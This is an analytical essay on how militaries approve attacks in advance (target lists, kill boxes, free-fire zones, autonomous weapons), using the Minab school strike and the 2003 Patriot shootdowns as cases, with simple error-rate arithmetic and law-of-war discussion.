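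The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. In Bloomberg's, staff wrongly assumed that software would alert them to stale records, while in CNN's the alerts existed and commanders overrode them. The officers who approved the list may have seen warnings that the people working later in Maven did not, but this is a guess. The difference matters for the remedy, because better software would address the problem Bloomberg describes but not a commander's decision to override a working alert.

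A review by the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm might also have helped. These teams used to review planned strikes routinely, though this was not mandatory. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who would be there and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. Because this review starts from the surroundings, it depends less than the other checks on how the target file labels the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Officials could not tell Bloomberg whether a review would have raised questions about the site. Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

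### The missiles and the dead

The missiles struck during lessons on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Accounts differ on how many there were. Officials cited by Bloomberg count two Tomahawk cruise missiles on the building and its grounds. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second hit that room. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) mentions a single Tomahawk. Newswav, using satellite images, counts at least six strikes inside the naval base and one more on the school. Satellite images show only damage, so two hits on one building could look like one.

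Early reports also left it unclear whether the missile had missed its target. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story from March, describes a strike intended for the neighbouring Guard facility. In the later Bloomberg account, the school site was itself on the target list. The precise hits on the base next door fit Bloomberg's account better. At Minab the coordinates were apparently right and the description of the site was wrong, so better aim would not have saved anyone at the school. In Belgrade, planners meant to strike a real military agency but had the wrong coordinates for it.

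Some counts put the dead at just over 150 and others at 175 or more. Airwars, an organisation that investigates civilian casualties, has the firmest minimum because it identified at least 157 of the dead by name, partly by reconstructing family trees. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, or 182 in all, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students. The senators used a figure of at least 175, about 120 of them children. Some of the confusion may come from the number 168, which Livingstone gives as the minimum for everyone killed and Iranian state media give for children alone.

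### What the Pentagon has disclosed

Anyone with commercial satellite images can check that the school had separated from the base, but nearly everything reported about what happened inside the Pentagon comes from anonymous sources. The claim that the targeting data was outdated has the widest support. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that old targeting data might explain the mistake. The same day, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the inquiry's initial finding with its own sources, and two people told Reuters that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The claim that commanders ignored warnings for "expediency" is less well supported, because Straight Arrow News, Aydogan and Antena 3 CNN all repeat it from the same CNN report, which relies on three sources.

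Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, but that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. The investigators had given their findings to Centcom in April. A US official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could delay the deadline by not declaring it complete. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional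 news site, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. By then a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Secrecy also affects the list itself, because the assessment after an attack is supposed to inform later targeting. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes three stages of this assessment. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two, which establish basic facts such as whether the strike hit and damaged its target. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Centcom had also restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers, although other commanders were still striking Iran and might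 have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. Another of CNN's sources disputed this. An independent investigation is probably better at finding out who was at fault. But the people who maintain the database needed to know quickly what kind of error to look for in the other records, and the Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war.

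### How quickly a list goes wrong

How many other entries on a list like this are likely to be wrong? That depends on how often military sites turn civilian and how often somebody checks. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of becoming civilian in any year. The rate is invented, and it stays the same from year to year and from site to site. The probability that a site has changed *t* years after the last check is then

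P(changed) = 1 − e^(−0.01*t*)

For an entry ten years old this gives about 9.5 per cent, so of 1,000 such entries about 95 now describe civilian places.

Now suppose staff revalidate the entries in rotation, so that they check each one every *T* years and remove it if the site has changed. At any moment the entries' ages are spread evenly between zero and *T*, and the average share that has changed is

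1 − (1 − e^(−0.01*T*)) / (0.01*T*)

With a three-year rotation this comes to about 15 entries in 1,000.

| How staff maintain 1,000 entries | Checks per year | Wrong entries at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|
| No checks for ten years | 0 | 95 |
| A check every five years | 200 | 25 |
| A check every three years | 333 | 15 |
| A check every year | 1,000 | 5 |
| A check every three years that catches only half the changed sites | 333 | 43 |

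The last row shows the long-run result of careless checking. A reviewer who rereads the folder without looking at the place misses most changes but still renews the date on the record, so an outdated entry looks current. This may have happened to the Minab entry if, as Kaine wrote, staff kept revalidating it.

The table's three-year and five-year rows match a reported American rule. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal requirements call for revalidating developed targets every three to five years. He said that facility records went years without review, that analysts repeatedly warned their superiors, and that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. He also said the database held hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, only a small fraction of them fully developed. This is one man's account, but it fits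 what CNN's sources said about the age of the records.

At the invented rate, even full compliance with the rule would leave between 15 and 25 wrong entries in 1,000. A force that struck all 1,000 on the first day would hit that many civilian places, though some might be empty warehouses rather than schools. If the true rate were 0.2 per cent, the ten-year-old list would hold about 20 wrong entries and the list on a three-year rotation about 3. The ten-year-old list holds more than six times as many errors at either rate, so the comparison doesn't depend much on the invented number.

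The model's least realistic assumption is that sites change at a steady rate. Real changes come in clusters, for instance when an army closes a string of bases in one year, or when families fleeing a war move into barracks that soldiers have just left. A three-year rotation could miss a whole cluster, so routine revalidation doesn't replace checking each site shortly before the attack. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Cloud or a shortage of recent pictures might slow the work, but a force with weeks to plan could probably manage it.

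Another remedy is to let entries lapse after a set time unless someone rechecks them, much as permission under a retained rule can end after a fixed period. At Minab, an old entry stayed available unless someone removed it, and a senior officer could accept it despite the warning. If entries lapsed, some real headquarters would escape attack on the first day, and the enemy might use them to kill people. Commanders would have to weigh that risk against the strikes on civilians that the rule prevented. But the staff would have a strong reason to recheck the entries they most wanted to use.

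### Lists of people, and lists that software proposes

Armed forces can also list people for attack, and these entries go out of date faster than entries for buildings. Someone has to find a listed person again each time, often through a phone, a car or a house. Suppose 10 per cent of listed fighters leave their group each year and 30 per cent of the phones used to track them pass to someone else. If these changes are independent, after one year only 63 per cent of the entries still lead to the listed person and that person is still a fighter. The others may lead to a man who has gone back to farming, or to a fighter's younger brother who now has the phone.

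Approval also settles less when the target is a person. Staff can study the streets around a fixed building and estimate in advance whom an explosion would hurt. They can't do this for a man who may be at a training camp or a wedding, so they can't judge proportionality until someone finds him. An attack can also become unlawful if a listed civilian stops taking part in the fighting or a listed soldier surrenders. Listing a person therefore authorises a search for him and records a judgement that he is worth attacking, but whoever finds him must still decide whether he remains a lawful target and whether the attack would be proportionate.

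Outsiders can also check lists of places more easily than lists of people. Journalists and human rights groups used satellite images to show that the Minab school had been separated from the base. No comparable image can show that a man has left an armed group, and he may not know that he is on a list.

As lists grow, commanders may approve a method for producing entries and give each entry only a brief look. Press reports from the Iran war show signs of this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, a model made by xAI. It isn't clear whether "generated" means that the model discovered new targets in raw imagery or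 picked entries from an existing database. According to Bloomberg, the record for the Minab site was in the database before Maven recommended it.

The Pentagon also reportedly aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 167 people working at the same time. A smaller team would have to rely on the method that generated the targets, and the commander would really be deciding whether that method was good enough.

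A commander who asks how often a method for listing targets is wrong can easily be misled by the answer. Suppose a program searches the records of a million adults, 20,000 of whom are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The resulting list contains 18,000 fighters and 9,800 non-fighters, so about 35 per cent of the names are wrong. A commander who is told, truthfully, that the program wrongly flags only one non-fighter in a hundred could conclude that 99 per cent of the list is correct.

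A method's measured error rate also goes out of date. If the program recognises fighters by how they use their phones, and the fighters change their habits after the first strikes, the program will miss more of them and may start flagging people who behave as the fighters used to. Staff who tested the program in January would have to test it again in March, on people whose real status they have established some other way.

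## Kill boxes and free-fire zones

A target list is little help against a moving army, because tanks found in a wood in the morning may be forty kilometres away by dusk. Commanders can instead approve an area for attack in advance. They mark off a block of ground and the air above it, set the hours, and let aircrews attack the enemy forces they find there without radioing the ground commander each time.

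The call that crews no longer make in a kill box mainly serves to protect their own side. In the launcher example, an unprepared staff took six minutes to check that friendly aircraft and troops were clear, while a prepared staff took one. A kill box saves similar time on every target in the block. Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*, say its entire purpose is to show crews that the different parts of the force have already coordinated.

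### Setting up a box

Ground commanders often draw a fire support coordination line on the map ahead of their troops. Short of the line, an aircrew normally needs the ground commander's approval for each strike, because friendly soldiers may be nearby. Beyond it, crews have more freedom but must still inform the commanders whose forces a strike might affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) treats a kill box as an exception to these rules. Inside one, crews can attack ground targets without calling the commander who established it and without a controller directing the final attack run.

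Suppose the commander of the land forces expects an enemy armoured brigade to drive down a valley between 14:00 and 18:00. Staff begin with a reference grid, currently the Global Area Reference System, which divides the world into cells of 30 minutes (half a degree) of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Each cell is about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) from north to south. Cells are narrower from east to west because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, and at 30 degrees north they are about 26 nautical miles (48 kilometres) wide.

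A whole cell at that latitude covers some 2,700 square kilometres, far more than one valley. The grid's smallest subdivision is 5 minutes on a side, roughly nine kilometres by eight. According to the US Army's *Fire Support* (2011), staff can also draw the box along clear terrain features or as a circle around a point.

Next they choose a colour. A blue kill box is for attacks from the air. It typically extends from a set altitude down to the ground, and the army's guns don't normally fire into or through it. A purple kill box also allows artillery and rocket fire, which the staff separate from aircraft by height. They might reserve the layer between 15,000 and 25,000 feet for aircraft, with shells staying below it and long-range rockets passing above it. A purple box allows more firepower, but if a gunner or pilot gets a height wrong, a shell or rocket could hit an aircraft.

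The land commander establishes the box on the joint force commander's authority, after consulting neighbours whose aircraft and guns it affects. Staff then publish its name, boundaries, altitudes and hours. They can write "on order" instead of hours, and the box then stays closed until someone orders it opened. They never reuse a name, presumably so that nobody mistakes an old box for a new one.

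If there is a hospital in the valley, staff can put a no-fire area around it inside the box. Such restrictions override the box's general permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions to a no-fire area: the headquarters that created it may approve a particular mission, and troops under attack from inside it may respond with the minimum force they need. Staff are supposed to build these restrictions from the no-strike and restricted target lists, so a clinic missing from the no-strike list will probably have no protective area in the box.

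When the kill box opens at 14:00, controllers send in aircraft. The US Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) describes crews who wait in the air with a list of target priorities until a controller directs them to a kill box or another area. They should be ready to switch to a backup target if they find nothing, which reduces the pressure to find something worth bombing.

Crews attacking inside an open box don't have to queue for clearance, and the time this saves matters most when many targets appear together. If one officer has to clear every strike in a valley and each request takes six minutes, he can clear ten an hour. If crews find 60 vehicles in the first two hours, he will have cleared 20 strikes by then, and another 40 requests will be waiting while the aircraft burn fuel and the column drives on.

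In return, friendly troops have to stay out. A battalion 30 kilometres from the edge of the box, advancing at 15 kilometres an hour, will reach it at 16:00, halfway through the period when the box is open. Somebody must halt the battalion or close the box early, and tell every crew. Fillman and DeFore report that, in a 2021 test, staff at all levels still had to track each box's status manually. A pilot who misses the message could bomb his own side's tanks under a permission that was justified when the commander gave it.

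### From map grid to manual

Planners in South Korea and West Germany devised kill boxes in the late 1970s as a grid for controlling airspace quickly and coordinating attacks by aircraft, helicopters and artillery. Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* dates their first use to 30 January 1991, during the Gulf War. Air commanders used them beyond the coordination line to keep aircraft attacking Iraqi ground forces out of each other's way. Pilots known as killer scouts passed on target information and managed the aircraft assigned to particular boxes.

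*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) gives the size of the 1991 boxes as both 30 degrees by 30 degrees and 30 nautical miles long. The first figure must be a mistake for 30 minutes of arc, because 30 degrees of latitude is 1,800 nautical miles, and a box that size starting in Kuwait would reach north to roughly the latitude of St Petersburg. According to a history of the air campaign quoted in Defense One, a single quadrant covered almost the area of New York City, which roughly fits a quarter of a 30-minute box.

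In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the US air command for the region divided each kill box into nine "keypads" of about ten nautical miles on a side. While a box was open, the land forces kept their shells and rockets below an agreed altitude. The planners had called every square on the map a kill box, so a closed one could be used for any other activity, and a controller might tell a pilot to proceed to a kill box for refuelling. The label was therefore little guide to whether anyone had cleared attacks there, and Fillman and DeFore write that these squares didn't imply any prior coordination.

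After the invasion, officers recommended sending aircraft to a kill box only to attack targets, and using a separate grid for everything else. Some also thought the name too barbaric, but the working groups kept it. The first manual shared by the US services, published in June 2005, adopted the separate grid and introduced the blue and purple types. The 2009 revision based the boxes on the new global grid and added a kill box coordinator. It left out a proposed replacement, the "joint fires area", partly because the software to run it wasn't ready. US forces in Korea nevertheless used a version of that proposal, with colours for different altitude layers.

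The manual was written on the assumption that the new kill box would become an option in the software that produces the airspace control order, the document that sets out who is using which airspace. Officials added a code for it, KILLBX, to the 2006 message format, but the air operations software stayed on the 2004 format, which had no such code, so units improvised. The 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions that were correct as doctrine but impossible to carry out on the systems in use, and staff discovered this only in 2020.

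In December 2021 the services tested a way of building a kill box from the old codes. They included it in the next edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), which is not available to the public. Fillman and DeFore, writing before publication, say the revision calls for every box to appear on the airspace control order or an update to it, with other options for targets that appear too suddenly for this process. Early in past campaigns, staff may have issued as many as 12 updates a day.

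The long mismatch was dangerous because a decision made in advance protects only the people who receive it. A pilot might know that a commander has opened a blue box while an artillery battery's screen shows nothing there, and the battery could then fire through the pilot's airspace without knowing the box is open. The risk is greatest near friendly troops. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes* outlines a doctrine revision that clarified how crews should attack inside a kill box short of the coordination line.

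### A tank and a delivery truck

At 15:00 a pilot over the valley sees a tank and, a kilometre behind it, a delivery truck, both inside the open kill box. The pilot doesn't have to call the land commander about either, but has to treat them very differently.

| Question | Tank | Delivery truck |
|---|---|---|
| Has the land commander cleared air attacks here at this hour? | Yes, by opening the box | Yes, by opening the box |
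| Do friendly shells stay out of the aircraft's airspace? | Yes, if everyone follows the plan | Yes, if everyone follows the plan |
| Is the vehicle a lawful target? | Yes, once the crew identifies it as an enemy tank | Only if there is evidence of military use, such as a load of ammunition |
| Who else might the attack harm? | The crew has to look | The crew has to look |
| May the crew attack? | Yes, if the rules of engagement allow it and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive | Not on what it has seen so far |

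The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that attacks in a kill box must comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and that designating one is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately". The crew must still positively identify the target, to whatever standard its orders set. An open box therefore differs from a weapons free order, which lets crews fire at unidentified aircraft. Defense One quotes Greg Defore, an Air Force major who probably co-wrote the 2022 article, as saying in 2003 that a crew might hold fire even when certain that a vehicle wasn't friendly, because it could be "a humanitarian food truck or a farm vehicle".

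The tank needs checking too, because it might belong to a friendly unit that has taken a wrong turn, or be standing beside refugees who weren't there when the staff drew the box.

The radio call that a kill box removes is meant to protect friendly troops, but the officer who answers may also know the district. If a crew reports a white truck heading south past the mill, he might say that it delivers bread every afternoon. Suppose crews propose to attack 100 vehicles and have mistaken five civilian ones for military ones. If ground officers would have recognised two of the five, removing the calls means that those two are attacked with whoever is in them, even though the legal standard hasn't changed. Staff could recover some of this knowledge by asking patrols about civilian traffic before opening the box.

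Without such preparation, one crew may make the whole judgement about the truck, perhaps without anyone else checking it before the bomb falls. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a single aircrew could sometimes carry out every step from finding a target to assessing the strike, and also have the authority to approve the attack. The US Air Force warns that attacks on mobile or short-notice targets allow less mission planning and so raise the risk to civilians.

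### When presence becomes the evidence

US doctrine also includes a "free-fire area", into which any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. Usually only a commander at division level or above can establish one. It speeds up supporting fire and gives pilots somewhere to jettison bombs. Despite the name, it removes only the need for further coordination, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the same warning about indiscriminate fire as they do for kill boxes.

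During the Vietnam War, American forces treated stretches of countryside as enemy territory, with the approval of South Vietnamese officials, after warning the inhabitants to leave or moving them out. Troops could then assume that anyone who remained in these free-fire zones was hostile. But many villagers stayed, or came back to their fields and homes. A pilot in an open kill box has to identify a truck before attacking it, whereas in a free-fire zone the truck's presence was supposed to be enough to show that it was hostile.

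After a warning to leave, a person's presence in the zone is some evidence that he is a fighter, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a district has 10,000 civilians and 500 fighters, and after a warning nine in ten civilians leave while all the fighters stay. The share of fighters rises from one person in 21 to one in three, so a soldier who shoots whoever he sees will still kill about two civilians for every fighter. If half the fighters also heed the warning, only one person in five is a fighter. Even if all 500 fighters stay, they will make up nine in ten of those remaining only if no more than 55 of the 10,000 civilians stay too.

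The civilians who remain also probably differ from those who leave. People who can't walk far stay, as do those caring for them. Others have animals to feed, haven't heard the warning, or think the road is more dangerous than their house. None of these reasons for staying is evidence that they are fighting, and some make it less likely.

Additional Protocol I, adopted two years after the Vietnam War ended, doesn't allow attackers to assume that people who stay in an area after a warning are hostile. Article 57 requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. Civilians who ignore the warning keep their protection, because staying at home isn't taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 50(1) adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, a presumption that a free-fire zone reverses for everyone inside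 it.

Article 51(5)(a) forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one objective. If a village has a mortar at one end and a command post at the other, an attacker may strike each, subject to the other rules, but may not draw a line around both and shell everything inside it. The ban doesn't cover two tank companies in empty desert, which is one reason a kill box over open country raises fewer legal difficulties than one over a city.

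An army may still have lawful reasons to fire at ground rather than at identified people. Many governments hold that a piece of land, such as a mountain pass the enemy needs, can be a military objective. A commander could then shell the pass to close it. But any herders living there would remain civilians, and the commander would have to consider the harm to them when judging proportionality.

The best argument for a free-fire zone is that some places have no civilians left, so requiring soldiers to identify every person there before firing puts them at risk without protecting anyone. A finding that a place is empty may be correct when it is made, but like an entry on a target list, it goes out of date, and it can do so within hours if people start coming home. Their return is also less likely to be noticed in a free-fire zone, because troops who record everyone they kill there as an enemy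 will produce reports showing that no civilians were present.

### Chamayou, Defense One and targeted killing

In *The Kill Box* (2015), an excerpt from a book on drones, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou quotes the rule that crews may attack without further coordination with the commander who established the box. He concludes that inside the box "one may fire at will", and calls it a "temporary autonomous zone of slaughter". This is wrong about the doctrine, since a crew that doesn't need to call the ground commander must still identify its target. But the conclusion is understandable, because the kill box entry in the 2011 Army manual leaves out the reminder about the law and the rules of engagement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff include in theirs, even though the law applied in both cases.

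Chamayou cites a 2005 memo in which the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended kill boxes to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for counterinsurgency. Commanders could size them for open country or cities and open or close them quickly. Chamayou reasons that if a box can be any size and last any length of time, a government could open a tiny one around a single person anywhere in the world. He thinks precise weapons encourage this, because officials can more easily justify a strike far from any battlefield if they can confine the explosion to one room.

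The memo is evidence that senior people wanted to use kill boxes against insurgents, but not that anyone opened one outside a war zone. Chamayou presents the tiny boxes as a possibility that the model allows us to imagine. In a country where the attacker has no artillery or troops, the term is mostly a metaphor, since a formal kill box around one house would serve little purpose with so few friendly forces to coordinate.

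The metaphor does reflect a real legal dispute about where the law of war applies. Some American lawyers argue that an armed conflict follows its participants wherever they go. Chamayou contrasts them with the jurist Mary Ellen O'Connell, who holds that the law of war allows battlefield weapons only where organised groups are engaged in intense fighting, and that US drone strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen were therefore illegal. If she is right, those strikes were illegal however carefully the crew identified the target. Even if the other lawyers are right, the crew must still establish that the person is a lawful target, and drawing a box around him does not establish that.

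According to Defense One, kill boxes worked in 1991 and early in the later wars because enemy forces were recognisable and crews had to identify their targets. It accuses the US military of later combining the boxes with kill lists and software that picked out suspicious patterns of behaviour. Analysts might trace a phone that had called certain numbers, and commanders might then open a box at the phone's location and authorise soldiers to kill everyone inside. By this account, someone could be treated as guilty afterwards simply for having been in a box.

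An order like that would create a free-fire zone, whatever it was called. But the article cites no specific strike or order as an example, and its statement that the Pentagon has no formal kill box doctrine overlooks the 2005 manual. Drones and kill boxes do overlap in official practice. Fillman and DeFore note that crews of the MQ-9, a large armed drone, can use the boxes for air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the fighting and is a different task from hunting one person through his phone.

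Only the criticism about identification holds up. If software marks a man as a fighter because of the phone numbers he calls, and commanders accept that as proof, they make the same kind of mistake as the soldier in the free-fire zone, who also treats something many civilians do as proof that a person is an enemy. A rule that requires positive identification gives little protection if the people applying it accept such weak evidence.

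### "Kill zones" in Gaza and Ukraine

News reports from Gaza and Ukraine often mention "kill zones", which are easy to confuse with kill boxes. In Gaza the phrase usually refers to areas where Israeli troops are accused of treating anyone who entered as a target. Such an area would be a free-fire zone, because troops would be treating a person's location as proof of hostility. Israel says that its forces attack military targets and follow international law. The dispute is mainly about the facts, and a written order to identify people before firing wouldn't settle it if soldiers in practice fired on sight.

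In Ukraine a kill zone is generally the strip along the front where small drones watch the roads and fields and attack much of what moves. No commander has to establish it or set its hours, and its depth depends on how far the drones can fly. Both armies' drones cover much of the same ground. A drone pilot often has a camera view of the target until the last moments, so he may be better able than a fighter pilot to tell a supply truck from a family leaving with its furniture. But because everyone knows the strip is dangerous, he may assume that only a soldier would drive through it.

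## Advance decisions carried out by autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits a description that engineers and officers have already written in terms a sensor can measure. Nobody has to look at the target before the strike. By contrast, a drone pilot who assumes that only soldiers use a road can still change his mind when he sees a truck carrying a sofa.

Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, distinguished in a 2019 paper between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". An artillery officer fires at a particular place and time because someone believes the target will be there. A commander who launches a weapon to search for tanks chooses a type of object, and the weapon's sensor readings determine where and when the explosion happens.

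### Turning orders into settings

Most of the orders that commanders give human crews in advance have a rough counterpart in the settings of an autonomous weapon.

| Order to a human crew | Setting in the weapon | What people decide before activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on whom or what to attack | Target profile | Which sensor readings trigger a strike |
| Approved target list | Stored signatures | Which types of object, or which individual ships, to attack |
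| Boundaries of a kill box | Search area | Where the weapon may look for a match |
| Hours when the box is open | Active period | When it starts and stops looking |
| Limit on what a subordinate may do without asking | Limit on engagements | How many times it may strike |
| Power to call off an attack | Abort link | Who can stop it, and what it does if the link fails |

The biggest difference is that a pilot in an open kill box must still identify a tank before attacking it, whereas an autonomous weapon relies on a target profile instead of a pilot's identification.

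A landmine has one of the simplest target profiles. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat is also heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which rules out most people on foot but not a farmer's tractor. Other weapons use the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. A weapon set to recognise the sounds of particular enemy warships would respond to very little else.

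An order to attack enemy tanks relies on the soldier's understanding of the word "enemy". An autonomous weapon's sensors can't measure whether a tank belongs to the enemy, so engineers have to give the weapon a target profile based on something they can measure, such as a hot engine of a certain shape. The weapon will miss a tank that has stood with its engine off if the profile is too narrow, and will also attack lorries if it is too broad.

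Whoever activates the weapon therefore has to know what else fits the profile. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of any vehicle engine. If testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, it would perform perfectly, and they might tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. The commander could then launch it over a road full of family cars without realising the danger.

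Machine learning makes it harder to predict what an autonomous weapon will attack. Engineers can train software on thousands of pictures of tanks without ever specifying which features it should use, and they may be unable to work out afterwards which ones it does use. The software can misidentify an object as a tank even if it doesn't look like one to a person, so testers who try tractors and buses may not think to test the object that triggers a strike.

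Designers could add exceptions, for example by preventing a strike on anything that carries a red cross. Like a no-strike list, such exceptions protect only what someone thought to include. The red cross rule wouldn't protect an ambulance with muddy markings, or a van that villagers use as an ambulance. The legal presumption of civilian status applies whether or not a sensor can recognise these vehicles. Article 36 suggests that commanders shouldn't count on such exceptions when they estimate civilian harm. It is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since a ship's surroundings are easier to control.

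### From activation to impact

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a cycle in which the gun searches, detects an object, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without input from an operator. The last decision a person must make is therefore to put the gun into this automatic mode. Someone may still be able to switch it off, but an incoming missile leaves very little time.

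The same sequence can last hours with loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Sari lists two Israeli examples, Harpy and HAROP, among systems similar to Phalanx. The details of the following mission are hypothetical.

At noon a reconnaissance drone films enemy tanks in a valley and sees no civilian traffic. Staff program a munition with a target profile based on a tank's heat and shape, a search area of five by four kilometres, a two-hour active period and permission for one strike. The commander approves the mission at 13:50 and the operator launches the munition at 14:00. It reaches the valley at 14:15 and starts comparing its sensor readings with the profile. At 15:40 a vehicle matches. The munition dives and hits it 20 seconds later.

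Without an abort link, the last human decision is the launch, 100 minutes before the impact. The picture of the valley that the commander relied on is by then three hours and 40 minutes old. With a link, a supervisor could still stop the dive, but would have only 20 seconds to notice the match and recognise a mistake. If the enemy jams the link, the launch again becomes the last human decision, unless staff have set the munition to break off whenever it loses contact. They have to choose that setting in advance too, and a commander who expects jamming has a reason not to choose it, because the enemy could then protect its tanks with a jammer.

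What the user knows at activation varies a good deal between weapons.

| Weapon | Which particular target? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell fired at a parked tank | That tank, if the information is correct | At its coordinates | Within a minute or so |
| Phalanx in automatic operation | Unknown: whatever meets its threat criteria | Near the ship | At any moment while it is on |
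| The loitering munition above | Unknown: whatever vehicle matches | Somewhere in 20 square kilometres | At any moment in two hours |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Unknown: anything heavy enough | Exactly where someone laid it | At any time until it stops working or someone removes it |

Knowing where a weapon will strike doesn't help much in predicting what it will hit if the time is left open. The soldier who lays a mine knows its position to within a few centimetres, but not whether a tank or a school bus will drive over it, perhaps after the war has ended. A ship's crew doesn't know which missile its Phalanx gun will shoot at, but this is less worrying because a missile is always a military object and carries nobody. Sari notes that forces have so far used such systems mainly against targets of this kind, in places with few civilians. Phalanx can still endanger a friendly aircraft that meets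 its targeting criteria.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions.

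According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for recognising such a missile drew on the many types available worldwide and were "very broad". The Tornado met these criteria once it began to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The army went to war against one enemy, with many allied aircraft overhead, using settings meant for every enemy the United States might face.

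A person still had to fire the Patriot. The crew had about a minute to decide, saw the symbol for an incoming missile and launched in self-defence. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and it blamed the rules for not being robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if a missile really had been coming.

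Here the missing reply to an electronic query counted as part of the evidence of a hostile missile, whereas in the earlier example it only left an aircraft unidentified. The Tornado's transponder probably had a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missiles fired themselves. The people who planned the Tornado's route home hadn't taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

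On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had mistaken an aircraft for a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people and machines worked together in the system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were possibly millions of opportunities for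 a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny failure rate could lead to deaths.

Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to switch the system on needs the rate per sortie and a forecast of how many friendly aircraft will pass. A crew looking at a symbol on the screen has to judge whether that particular alarm is real, so it needs something closer to the 18 per cent.

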